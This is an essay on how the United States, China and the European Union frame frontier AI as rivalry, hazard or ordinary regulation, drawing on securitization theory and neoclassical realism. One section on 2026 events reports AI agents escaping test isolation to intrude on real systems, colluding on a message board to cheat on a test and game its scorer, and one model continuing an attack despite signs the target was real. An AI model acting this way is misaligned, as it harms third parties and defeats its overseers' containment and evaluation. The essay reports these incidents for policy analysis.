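# How the United States, China and the European Union frame frontier AI: national security or ordinary regulation

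## What it means to frame frontier AI as a security matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write prose, translate, produce computer code and search software for flaws, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Current examples include Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT, from its competitor OpenAI. No fixed level of ability makes a model "frontier", and a model that leads the field one year is usually ordinary the next. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels broadly agree that such models pose dangers, but they disagree about what kind of problem those dangers are and therefore about who should handle them.

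To frame an issue is to present it so that one definition of the problem, one kind of authority and one kind of remedy seem to follow. When officials describe a powerful model as a weapon that a foreign spy might steal, they suggest that an intelligence agency should guard it, whereas describing it as a product with possible defects suggests a need for inspectors and technical standards. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a model sold commercially may also help an attacker break into a hospital's network, so governments have some room to choose between them. Scholars of international relations call the move from ordinary to exceptional treatment of an issue "securitization".

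### Rivalry, hazard and regulation

Three framings recur in government policy on frontier AI. The literature has no settled names for them, so plain labels will have to do.

Under the rivalry framing, AI is a security matter because a rival state might lead in it or exploit it. The White House used this framing when it titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Some companies use it too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, calls it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and names access to advanced chips as the most important ingredient.

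Under the hazard framing, AI is a security matter because AI systems or their misuse could cause grave harm, whoever builds them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, framed AI this way in December 2026. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency describing recent discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. American companies had made the discoveries, so the danger did not depend on China gaining an advantage. However, in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA also said that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

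Under the regulatory framing, AI is a product, a service or a market that ordinary law, standards and agencies can govern. The European Union's AI Act opens by stating that its purpose is to "improve the functioning of the internal market", the EU's single market in goods and services.

Rivalry with other countries and hazards from AI itself call for different policies, though people often conflate them because both are called "national security" concerns. A government worried about a rival wants its own companies to build faster and wants to deny the rival chips and know-how. A government worried about the systems themselves wants to test, delay or restrict them, and the models it can control are those of its own companies. One of the policy headings in "Winning the Race" is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". A government can thus treat leadership in AI as vital to the nation and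 AI safety rules as red tape without contradicting itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this combination defeats its own purpose because the case for speed lowers the safety thresholds that AI must meet, which lets unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and may leave the United States weaker against China. This is a forecast, and critics could reply that falling behind is also dangerous.

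Frontier AI can be framed as both a hazard and a matter of rivalry with China. A 2025 essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, lists loss of control over AI and its use by malicious actors among urgent security risks, then rates the possibility that China reaches artificial general intelligence first as at least as important. But framing AI as a rivalry can make the hazards harder to address. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny China, Beijing will suspect that every safety standard is a tool to exclude China.

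### Safety and security

Safety means protection against accidents and malfunction, while security means protection against adversaries who intend harm. For an AI model, the safety questions include whether it will give a dangerous answer by mistake or act beyond its instructions. The security questions include whether a spy can copy its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) and whether a criminal can use it to attack a bank. Some languages use one word for both meanings, such as the Chinese *anquan*.

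Safety engineers tend to publish failures so that others can avoid them, while security officers withhold details because an attacker may read them. "National security" is broader than "safety" or "security" because it concerns the protection of the state, and it can include a large enough accident. The British government changed the emphasis of its AI Safety Institute when it renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute continued to test the same companies' models.

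### Five markers of the framing a government acts on

Vocabulary is weak evidence, because an official can say "national security" at no cost. Five features of a policy tell more.

The first marker of how a government frames frontier AI is the threat it names. A foreign state suggests rivalry, a dangerous capability or failure suggests hazard, and harm to consumers or competition suggests regulation. The second is the body in charge. A leader's office or an intelligence agency suggests a security matter, while a ministry, regulator or standards organisation suggests ordinary regulation. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials shifting control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want a similar shift in the protection of the laboratories, which they call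 a national security responsibility and no longer a private business decision. The other markers are the legal power officials use, what they keep secret, and whether the duties they announce are binding.

Suppose a country requires developers to test each frontier model ten times in a simulated attack on a company's network, and forbids release if the model completes the attack even once. Legislators could write that rule as product law, or a security council could impose it.

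| Marker | Written as product law | Written as a security measure |
|---|---|---|
| Threat named | A defective product that may injure customers and third parties | Hostile states or criminals who would turn the model on power grids |
| Body in charge | A product-safety regulator, with a test from a standards body | The leader's security adviser, with an intelligence agency running the test |
| Legal power | A statute that covers every seller and allows appeal to a court | An emergency or export-control power, exercised by letter to one company |
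| Secrecy | The regulator publishes the method and a summary of results | The agency classifies both |
| Duties | Binding on all, with fines after a hearing | Binding at once on the recipient, or a promise given under pressure |

The test is the same in both columns and could run on the same computers, but the columns differ in who learns that a model failed, who can contest the finding, and whether a competitor faces the same duty. To tell hazard from rivalry, a reader has to look at the threat named and at whom the measure restrains, because the body, power and secrecy involved do little to separate the two. Officials are acting mainly on rivalry if the order keeps the model from foreigners but lets domestic customers have it, and they are acting on hazard if it stops release to everyone.

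Real cases can mix these framings. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. His proposal is close to the product-law column. Two days later the US Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, the letter told the company to "suspend all access" to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The use of export-control law and the nationality test fit the rivalry framing, but the effect did not, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale and the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal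 scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power of this kind but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

### The events of 2026

Two sets of events strengthened the case for the hazard framing. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, including on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

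Such tasks test skills one at a time, so AISI also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

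In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well ahead of AISI's February estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. AISI could not yet say whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino wrote that Anthropic's disclosure had strengthened the case for government action, when the White House was already considering executive measures.

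The other set of events involved AI agents, which are models that act on computers by themselves over many steps. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their cyber skills, and that they got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

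Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The reason that appeared most often in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators relied on data that OpenAI supplied, nearly all of it from one week in July, and did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked.

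OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, including three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest model carried on and the newest stopped. Anthropic judges the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. The company has an interest in that reading, though it also published facts that count against it, such as the oldest model's persistence.

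On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine test. AISI traced it to a challenge that it had run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI knew of no real-world harm but called the episode a serious security incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Incidents elsewhere affected governments. In September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a public portal for health-care statistics in June and reached non-public files, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

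These intrusions are hard to classify as either safety or security problems. They looked like attacks to the organisations affected, but no human adversary directed them, and their causes were faults in training, testing and containment. Each framing can accommodate them. A regulator can cite them as a reason for testing standards and compulsory incident reports. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an article on US Representative Lieu's website, presents the intrusions as a national security concern and calls for a "kill switch". They can also be framed in terms of international rivalry, because commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's investigators when they tried to analyse the break-in, and the team turned to a Chinese model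 instead, as an essay in War on the Rocks notes.

### Where the three powers stand

In these incidents, every model whose maker is known came from an American company, which reflects a wider imbalance between countries. Common measures of this imbalance are the number of leading models a country produces and the computing power ("compute") it has to train and run them. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses a database of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, in which the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute as of August 2026.

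Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15%. These shares are approximate at best, since the public record of such clusters is incomplete, and they are more than a year old.

China trails the United States by much less in its best models than in hardware. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's top models trailed American ones by "several months or more". He added that Chinese policymakers focus less on artificial general intelligence than on spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. Chips still matter when models are close. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that training a leading model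 takes only a fraction of a company's compute, so a country with less compute can still train competitive models but lack the capacity to serve many users, try many approaches and support many firms.

The European Union has few frontier developers, so its rules for the most capable models apply largely to companies based elsewhere. Segal places it with India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states among the "middle" AI powers, which hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain or to profit from using AI widely.

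## High politics, low politics and securitization

Scholars of international relations have long divided government business into high politics and low politics. High politics covers matters that touch a state's survival or vital interests, such as war and alliances, and leaders and security bodies usually handle these themselves. Low politics covers economic, technical and welfare matters, such as tariffs or product standards, which leaders usually leave to ministries, regulators and firms. Scholars disagree about whether the distinction reflects real differences between issues or only how people classify them. Frontier AI's category could therefore depend on the nature of the technology or on a classification that politicians can change.

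### The distinction and its critics

The distinction became prominent in an argument about European integration. In the early 1960s the members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, were merging their markets quickly. Neofunctionalist scholars expected cooperation to spill over from trade into foreign policy and defence. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France's representatives from the Community's meetings. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, explained why this spread had stalled.

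His explanation is based on how governments weigh gains and losses. In trade or agriculture, a government will accept a loss on one bargain because it expects to gain on the next, so a vague plan that promises something to everyone can win support. But gains elsewhere, such as cheaper grain, do not make up for a loss on a vital issue, such as control of the army. On those issues, a government would rather rely on itself, despite the uncertainty, than trust an arrangement it cannot control. Supporters of integration hoped to remove sovereignty gradually, like the leaves of an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments grow more watchful as the leaves come off. He also warned that quarrels over high politics could disrupt economic cooperation.

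In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) challenged the idea that security always comes first. They begin by quoting the American statesman Henry Kissinger as saying that the balance among major powers and the security of nations no longer defined "our perils or our possibilities". Under what they call complex interdependence, many channels connect societies besides their foreign ministries, military force plays a minor role, and no issue is permanently at the top of the agenda, so oil may dominate one year and currencies the next. On this view, AI has no fixed place on the agenda either.

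Kenneth Waltz, from the opposing realist school, also criticized the distinction between high and low politics. Realists hold that states must rely on their own power because no higher authority protects them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz called the distinction "misplaced" because states often use economic means for military and political ends, and military means for economic ones. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) quotes this criticism in a footnote, but its main text lists Waltz among the realists who made the distinction.

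Ripsman (2000), in *The Political Economy of Security*, gave three reasons for thinking the distinction between high and low politics is overdrawn. Military power rests on wealth and industry. States cannot simply take what they need for war, because they depend on foreign suppliers and on the consent of their own citizens. And they can pursue security by economic means, such as sanctions and aid. Ripsman also describes a dilemma that any government with an interest in AI chips will recognise. Making strategic goods at home costs more and may produce worse goods, as when Germany relied on inferior synthetic oil in the Second World War, but importing them risks an adversary cutting off the supply. He put his conclusion into the title of a later chapter, "False dichotomies: why economics is high politics", in *Guns and butter* (2005). Dombrowski (2005), in *The Political Economy of International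 Security*, the introduction to the same volume, agreed that events had reinforced the "illogic" of separating high and low politics.

These critics show that economic matters can decide whether a state is secure, but governments still handle economic and military matters differently. Tariff schedules and troop deployments go through different offices under different secrecy rules, and officials still argue over which office should handle a new issue. The distinction between high and low politics is therefore still useful for describing how officials sort issues, even if it is a poor guide to which issues are important.

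### High and low as politicians' labels

Casier (2020), in *Not on speaking terms, but business as usual*, classes an issue as high politics when political leaders treat it as vital to the state, and as low politics when they do not. Governments usually treat energy as commerce, but it became high politics during the oil embargo of 1973–74 and again when Russian gas stopped reaching several EU countries in 2006 and 2009.

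Casier wanted to explain why the EU and Russia maintained economic and educational ties while their political conflict continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The two sides suspended their partnership, imposed sanctions on each other and exchanged hostile speeches. Trade fell by more than a quarter in 2015 but had largely recovered by 2017. In 2016 Russia supplied a record 39.9% of the EU's imported gas, up from about a third before the crisis. Nearly 11,000 students took part in exchanges between 2015 and 2017. Realists would expect the security conflict to dominate everything else, and liberals would expect trade to soften the conflict, but neither happened.

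His answer comes from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people can think about something outside their immediate experience only by forming a mental picture of it, or "construal". The thing may be distant in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or be hypothetical. As the distance grows, people drop the details and keep a few general features, because those features stay the same whether the thing is near or far. Someone planning a holiday for next year thinks about rest, but the night before departure thinks about packing and train times.

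Casier applies this to states. A gas trader who deals with a Russian supplier every week has a detailed picture of the supplier from prices, volumes and repairs. A head of government has to judge the Russian state's intentions, which nobody can observe directly, and so relies on a general picture drawn largely from ideology. When tension rises, that picture becomes more rigid, and the leader interprets each new action in light of the intention already attributed to the other side.

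It follows that cooperation in low politics should rarely soften high politics, because a trader's detailed experience does not change a leader's general picture. Conflict in high politics should also rarely spread to low politics by itself, because too many firms and officials have their own reasons to keep cooperating. It spreads mainly when leaders decide that it should, as they do with sanctions. Even then it may not spread far. Russia's ban on European farm products, for example, did not extend to other trade. Hoffmann, by contrast, thought conflict could spread to low politics without a decision by leaders.

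The evidence for this theory is thin, because Casier inferred how abstractly people were thinking from what leaders said rather than measuring it. A simpler explanation, which Casier cites as a parallel, would fit the same facts. The political scientist John Vasquez found that states cooperate more over tangible issues, especially when many actors are involved. Psychological distance also does not explain why governments facing the same rival label an issue differently. Neoclassical realists attribute this difference to domestic politics.

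Casier suggested that confrontation alongside business as usual might be the "new normal", but that coexistence lasted less than two years after he published. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil, and Russia cut off much of the gas it piped to Europe. Leaders took these steps deliberately, as Casier's account of downward movement requires.

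Distance may affect the rivalry and hazard framings of AI differently. An American president has no direct experience of a Chinese laboratory's intentions, so construal-level theory would predict sweeping and hostile language about them. A model's hazards are easier to examine directly. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, counted how many steps of a simulated attack Claude Mythos Preview completed. That count is the sort of detailed knowledge that Casier associates with low politics, but it concerns a danger that many officials regard as high politics.

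### How an issue becomes a security issue

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the best-known account of how an issue comes to be accepted as a security matter. The book, the central text of the Copenhagen School, places public issues on a scale. At one end, the state takes no interest in an issue. In the middle, politicians argue over it and legislate in the usual way. At the far end, they treat it as so urgent that the usual rules no longer apply. Securitization is the move to the far end, which happens through speech and persuasion and can occur whether or not the danger is real.

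Imagine a minister who tells parliament that the next large AI model could cripple the country's power grid, and who asks for authority to switch off data centres without a court order. The example contains all five elements of the theory:

- The minister is the speaker, whom the theory calls a securitizing actor.
- The grid, with the people who depend on it, is the referent object, the thing that the minister wants to protect.
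- The model is the existential threat, because the minister presents it as endangering the survival of the referent object.
- Parliament is the audience.
- Switching off data centres without a court order is the exceptional measure.

The speech is a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts its argument. For Buzan and his colleagues, the argument had to persuade enough people to make an emergency power legitimate, but the government did not have to use that power.

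Suppose the minister's opponent tells the same parliament that a rival state will dominate the country unless domestic companies build the next model first. The referent object is now the nation's independence, and the exceptional measure might be to exempt data centres from planning law. Both politicians are trying to securitize AI, but if parliament accepts the rivalry argument, switching off data centres will look like surrender. Securitization theory can account for both speeches, so the statement "the government has securitized AI" is incomplete without a description of the threat.

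A securitizing move can fail because the speaker lacks authority, because the audience doubts the danger, or because the audience accepts the danger but thinks ordinary law can deal with it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter attracted much attention, but no government imposed a moratorium.

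Casier describes an attempt to securitize gas that partly failed. The first Trump administration urged Europeans to replace Russian gas with American gas, which the energy secretary, Rick Perry, described as exporting "freedom". The argument worked mainly in countries such as Poland that had already decided to depend less on Russia. Casier suspects that the motive was largely commercial. Officials who describe AI as a vital interest may also have commercial motives. Securitization theory can't settle this, because its test is whether the audience accepted the claim, not whether the speaker was sincere.

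### Desecuritization and riskification

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred it because emergency treatment shuts out debate and gives power to whoever declares the emergency. An issue can be desecuritized without anyone announcing that the danger has passed. After the gas dispute of 2009, Russia and the EU signed an agreement to warn each other early of interruptions. They used it several times, and for some years energy was again a matter for traders and technicians.

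Max finds attempts at desecuritization in AI policy too. He cites European policymakers who answered American pressure over Chinese technology by pointing to the economic costs of cutting ties, and scientists who still publish openly and work across borders. Both groups shift attention from general talk of threat to particular costs and projects.

Some dangers fit neither ordinary politics nor emergency politics. In a 2012 article on climate change, Olaf Corry argued that politicians often invoke grave danger without asking for exceptional measures, a pattern he called "riskification". In his terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy army, and the response is to defend against it. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a warming atmosphere or a city built on a flood plain. Because no one can defeat such a condition, the response is a permanent programme,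 like a building code for fire safety, that is guided by precaution and makes the referent object (the thing being protected) less vulnerable and better governed.

Riskification describes much of what regulators do about frontier AI. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and the duty has no end date. A government can therefore accept that frontier AI could be catastrophic and still respond with routine testing and incident reports. But risk management can turn into the use of emergency powers, as when officials use a routine testing programme to block a model's release.

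### Max's "low" and "high" AGI

In October 2025 Max combined Casier's account with securitization theory and applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across many fields. He divides AGI into "low" systems, which companies sell to the public, and "high" systems, which states develop for defence and intelligence, and he expects the two to differ in many ways besides who uses them.

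| Feature | Low AGI | High AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Profit, convenience and productivity | Military and intelligence advantage |
| Design | Open to many kinds of input, with variable output | Closed and predictable, for specific missions |
| Accountability | Outward, to regulators and the public | Upward, through a secret chain of command |
| Pace | Product releases and quarterly earnings | Missions and geopolitical events |

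Max predicts that cooperation on low AGI, such as technical standards and safety research, will persist alongside an arms race in high AGI. This puts him at odds with scholars who treat AI governance as one field. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. The paper cites a Council of Europe inventory of 154 initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. Max accepts this description for commercial AI but thinks it fails for military AI, where rival states have no common rules that could overlap. He therefore thinks the important contests are about the boundary between the two. His example is the American controls on advanced chips in October 2022, which turned a commercial supply chain into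 a security matter.

His division is hard to apply because one commercial model can serve both markets. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell general-purpose models to businesses and the public. Max allows that civilian advances reach state programmes, but the routes he lists are staff movement, reverse engineering and espionage. Each requires the state to have a separate system of its own to improve, which a state does not need if it buys access to a company's model.

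Max could reply that his categories describe how people organise and use a system. Suppliers do adapt models for secret work, as Anthropic did with the versions of Claude it announced for American national-security customers in June 2025. This reply keeps the categories but concedes part of the claim about design. If the same underlying model can be "low" in an accountant's office and "high" in a military headquarters, its architecture does not reveal which kind it is. Similarly, when the US government used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's commercial models in June 2026, their legal status changed although the models themselves did not.

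Max also argues that commercial AI resists securitization because the people who work with it every day see gradual progress and manageable risks. The events of 2026 suggest that close knowledge of the technology can instead cause alarm. Anthropic knew Mythos Preview better than anyone and judged it too dangerous to release publicly.

Max's forecast of lasting coexistence also relies heavily on Casier's case. He writes that energy cooperation between the EU and Russia "persists" and calls the arrangement a stable equilibrium. That was a fair reading in 2020, but by 2025 war and sanctions had ended most of the cooperation. The example now suggests that trade can survive a political crisis for years and then collapse quickly once leaders decide to end it.

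### What would count against each theory

Hoffmann's argument would fail for AI if a government gave up control over something it considered vital in exchange for gains elsewhere. The United States might admit Chinese inspectors to its leading laboratories in return for lower tariffs. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue comes closer to such a trade than Hoffmann would have predicted. But supporters of the sale also argued that it would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which would be a security gain. Keohane and Nye's claim that the ranking of issues is open would be hard to maintain if security officials in every capital won every dispute with trade officials over AI for many years.

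Casier's account would be weaker if routine cooperation changed leaders' minds, for example if American and Chinese engineers agreed on a way to test models and both presidents then dropped their hostile language without striking any bargain of their own. It would also be weaker if universities and companies in the two countries broke off contact as tension rose, even though no government had told them to. The second case is hard to judge, because a company may leave a market when it merely expects a ban. Comparing how presidents and test engineers write about the same model would test the psychology more directly. If the engineers wrote just as abstractly, distance would not have the effect Casier attributes to it.

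Securitization theory is harder to disprove, because a scholar can argue in a circle by inferring from an emergency measure that the audience accepted the threat. Avoiding this requires separate evidence of acceptance from before the measure, such as a vote or an opinion poll. Studies that code official texts can find securitizing moves, but they cannot by themselves establish acceptance. The theory would be wrong about AI if governments regularly took exceptional measures without persuading anyone first, or if audiences accepted that AI threatened their survival but officials gained no new freedom of action. Secret or sudden orders are particularly hard to assess. The June 2026 order, for example, reached Anthropic in a letter, so it is unclear whose acceptance would have counted.

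Corry's concept implies that governments keep their measures in place over time. It would therefore describe AI policy badly if governments built testing programmes after a frightening incident and dismantled them once the public lost interest. It would also be a poor description if governments used such programmes only to justify bans.

Max's division would fail if armed forces and intelligence agencies kept using the same models as businesses, with the same design and update schedule. This condition is already partly met. The division would also fail if rival states agreed on verified limits to their military systems, because Max holds that secrecy and distrust rule out such agreements.

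## Neoclassical realism: how domestic politics filters outside pressure

Neoclassical realism, a theory of foreign policy, offers an explanation for why governments facing the same technology and the same rivals frame AI differently. According to the theory, states respond to international pressure, but domestic perceptions and institutions shape how they respond. Its supporters call these domestic factors "intervening variables" because they come between the pressure and the policy.

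### From power to policy

Rose (1998) named the theory in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, a review of five books on international politics. Kenneth Waltz's realism explained patterns across the international system, such as the conditions that make war between great powers more likely. Waltz doubted that anyone could build a proper theory of what a single state does, because foreign policy has both internal and external causes. Rose thought the five books had begun to build one.

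In Rose's account, the causal chain begins with relative power, meaning a state's material resources compared with those of other states. Relative power limits what a state can attempt, but Rose concludes that there is "no immediate or perfect transmission belt" between power and policy. Leaders act on their own estimate of relative power, and because that estimate can be wrong, policy may lag behind real changes in power for years. Leaders also need money, people and industry from their own society, and some states can draw on these more easily than others. Two countries with equal resources may therefore behave differently.

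Outside pressure usually rules out some options but leaves a government to choose among the rest. A country that lacks advanced chips, for example, cannot lead in training large models, but it can still subsidise chipmakers, rent foreign computing power or regulate foreign suppliers.

Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998), one of the five books, applies this reasoning to American history. By the 1880s the United States had one of the world's largest economies, yet it kept a small army and passed up many chances to expand abroad. Zakaria argues that this was because the central government was weak, with few officials and a Congress that often blocked presidents' plans. The country expanded in the 1890s, once presidents had a stronger administration behind them. Zakaria also found, as quoted in a note in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, that American leaders revised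 their view of national power suddenly, after wars and other crises, and paid less attention to statistics. If AI policy follows the same pattern, one shocking incident will change it more than years of steady improvement in test scores.

Rose contrasted the theory with three others. *Innenpolitik* theories (from the German for domestic politics) trace foreign policy to causes inside the state, such as its ideology or party system. They have trouble explaining why states with similar systems act differently. The United States and most EU members are market democracies, but they frame AI in different ways. Offensive realists think security is scarce, so states in similar positions will compete for advantage whatever their domestic politics. But states in similar positions do not always act alike. Defensive realists think security is often plentiful, and that rational states clash mainly when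 circumstances make them fear each other, as when military technology favours the attacker. They explain other aggression by adding domestic causes. Rose saw this as a weakness, though critics later said much the same of neoclassical realism.

### Four groups of domestic factors

Rose named perceptions and state structure as filters but did not settle on a full list. Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell (2016), in *Neoclassical realist theory of international politics*, sorted the domestic factors into four groups:

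- Leaders' images are the beliefs through which a leader interprets events, such as a conviction that a rival state is hostile.
- Strategic culture consists of assumptions about security that officials and much of the public share, and that outlast individual leaders.
- State–society relations determine whether the government can get what it needs from companies, citizens and organised groups.
- Domestic institutions are the laws and procedures that settle who may decide and who can block a decision.

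Leaders' images matter most in a crisis, when a president may have to decide within hours. Institutions and relations with society matter more over months and years, because legislatures then have time to amend a plan and companies to resist it. Strategic culture matters both in a crisis and over the longer term.

Ripsman and colleagues also argue that domestic filters matter more when a threat is unclear. A threat is clear if leaders can recognise it, know roughly how long they have, and can see which response is best. An army massing on the border meets all three conditions, and almost any government would mobilise against it. Frontier AI rarely meets them. Test results like those for Claude Mythos Preview do not show how soon similar models will spread, or whether testing, secrecy or faster development is the best defence. If the theory is right, governments should disagree most about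 distant dangers, such as loss of control over AI, and least about an attack already under way.

Neoclassical realists developed these ideas to explain how states respond to other states, so the ideas suit the rivalry framing better than the hazard framing. They can treat a hazard as a pressure that all states share, but they still rank relative power first. Their theory therefore implies that a government will accept safety measures that leave its position against rivals unchanged and resist those that slow only its own developers. For example, a test that delays a model by two weeks should meet little opposition, but a year-long pause should fail unless rivals pause too.

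### Why divided states respond too little

Randall Schweller, whose work Rose also reviewed, used domestic politics to explain "underbalancing", a state's failure to respond adequately to a dangerous rival. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he argued that a state's willingness to act depends on elite consensus, meaning that leading politicians and officials agree that a threat exists and on how to meet it, and on elite cohesion, meaning that the leadership is not deeply divided. Its ability to act depends on social cohesion, meaning that citizens accept their institutions and one another, and on how secure the government is in office, since weak governments avoid asking for sacrifices.

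France in the 1930s is one of his cases. French leaders could see Germany rearming, but left and right distrusted each other so deeply that many conservatives feared communism at home more than they feared Hitler. Governments rarely lasted a year. France responded hesitantly, although the threat was unusually clear.

Schweller's argument applies readily to a government whose officials disagree about AI. If some fear China, others fear the models and others fear overregulation, each camp can block part of what the others want, so the government is likely to end up with voluntary promises and partial measures. However, the term "underbalancing" assumes a correct level of response. Historians can judge France's response because Germany invaded in 1940, but nobody has such a benchmark for AI. A government that does little may be divided, or it may have judged the danger to be small. To tell which,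 a researcher would need evidence that officials considered the threat grave but failed to agree on a response.

### Predictions for AI policy

The table gives an observable indicator for each factor and a prediction for each power. The predictions are not findings; they follow from the theory and from broad features of each political system. Relative power comes first because the theory gives it priority.

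| Factor | What to observe | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative power | Shares of leading models and computing power | Rivalry framing, aimed at keeping a lead over China | Rivalry framing, aimed at catching up and needing fewer foreign chips | Regulatory framing, with some worry about foreign suppliers |
| Leaders' images | How leaders describe rivals and AI, and whether policy changes when they do | Sharp swings, since the president appoints the senior officials | Few swings while the same leader stays, and quick alignment with his statements | Little effect, since no single leader decides |
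| Strategic culture | Assumptions that recur in strategies under different leaders | Officials equate technological leadership with security and see limits on developers as a cost | Officials equate political stability and self-reliance with security, and worry about what models say as well as what they can do | Officials regard common rules as the EU's main source of influence and answer even grave hazards with law |
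| State–society relations | Whether companies can refuse, delay or rewrite official demands | Bargains with companies, and more voluntary duties than binding ones | Binding duties that companies seldom contest in public | Strict duties where foreign developers bear the cost, milder ones where European firms do |
| Domestic institutions | Who holds legal powers and who can veto their use | Executive orders and existing powers, which the next president can reverse | A line set by party leaders, with overlapping rules from several ministries | Market law from Brussels, and security measures from member states |
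| Elite and social cohesion | Public splits among officials, close votes, opinion polls | Partial measures while leaders disagree about the main danger | A strong response once the leadership agrees | A slow response when member states disagree |

Some of these predictions are weak tests, because almost any theory would predict that a country with a lead will defend it. Predictions on which the theories differ are better tests. Offensive realists would expect a new American president to make little difference to AI policy as long as China's position stayed the same, whereas neoclassical realists allow for a sharp change. Ripsman and colleagues' argument about clarity also implies that the three powers' policies should move closer together after an incident that makes the hazards of AI plain. If the policies moved further apart, that would count against the argument.

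### What studies of AI have found

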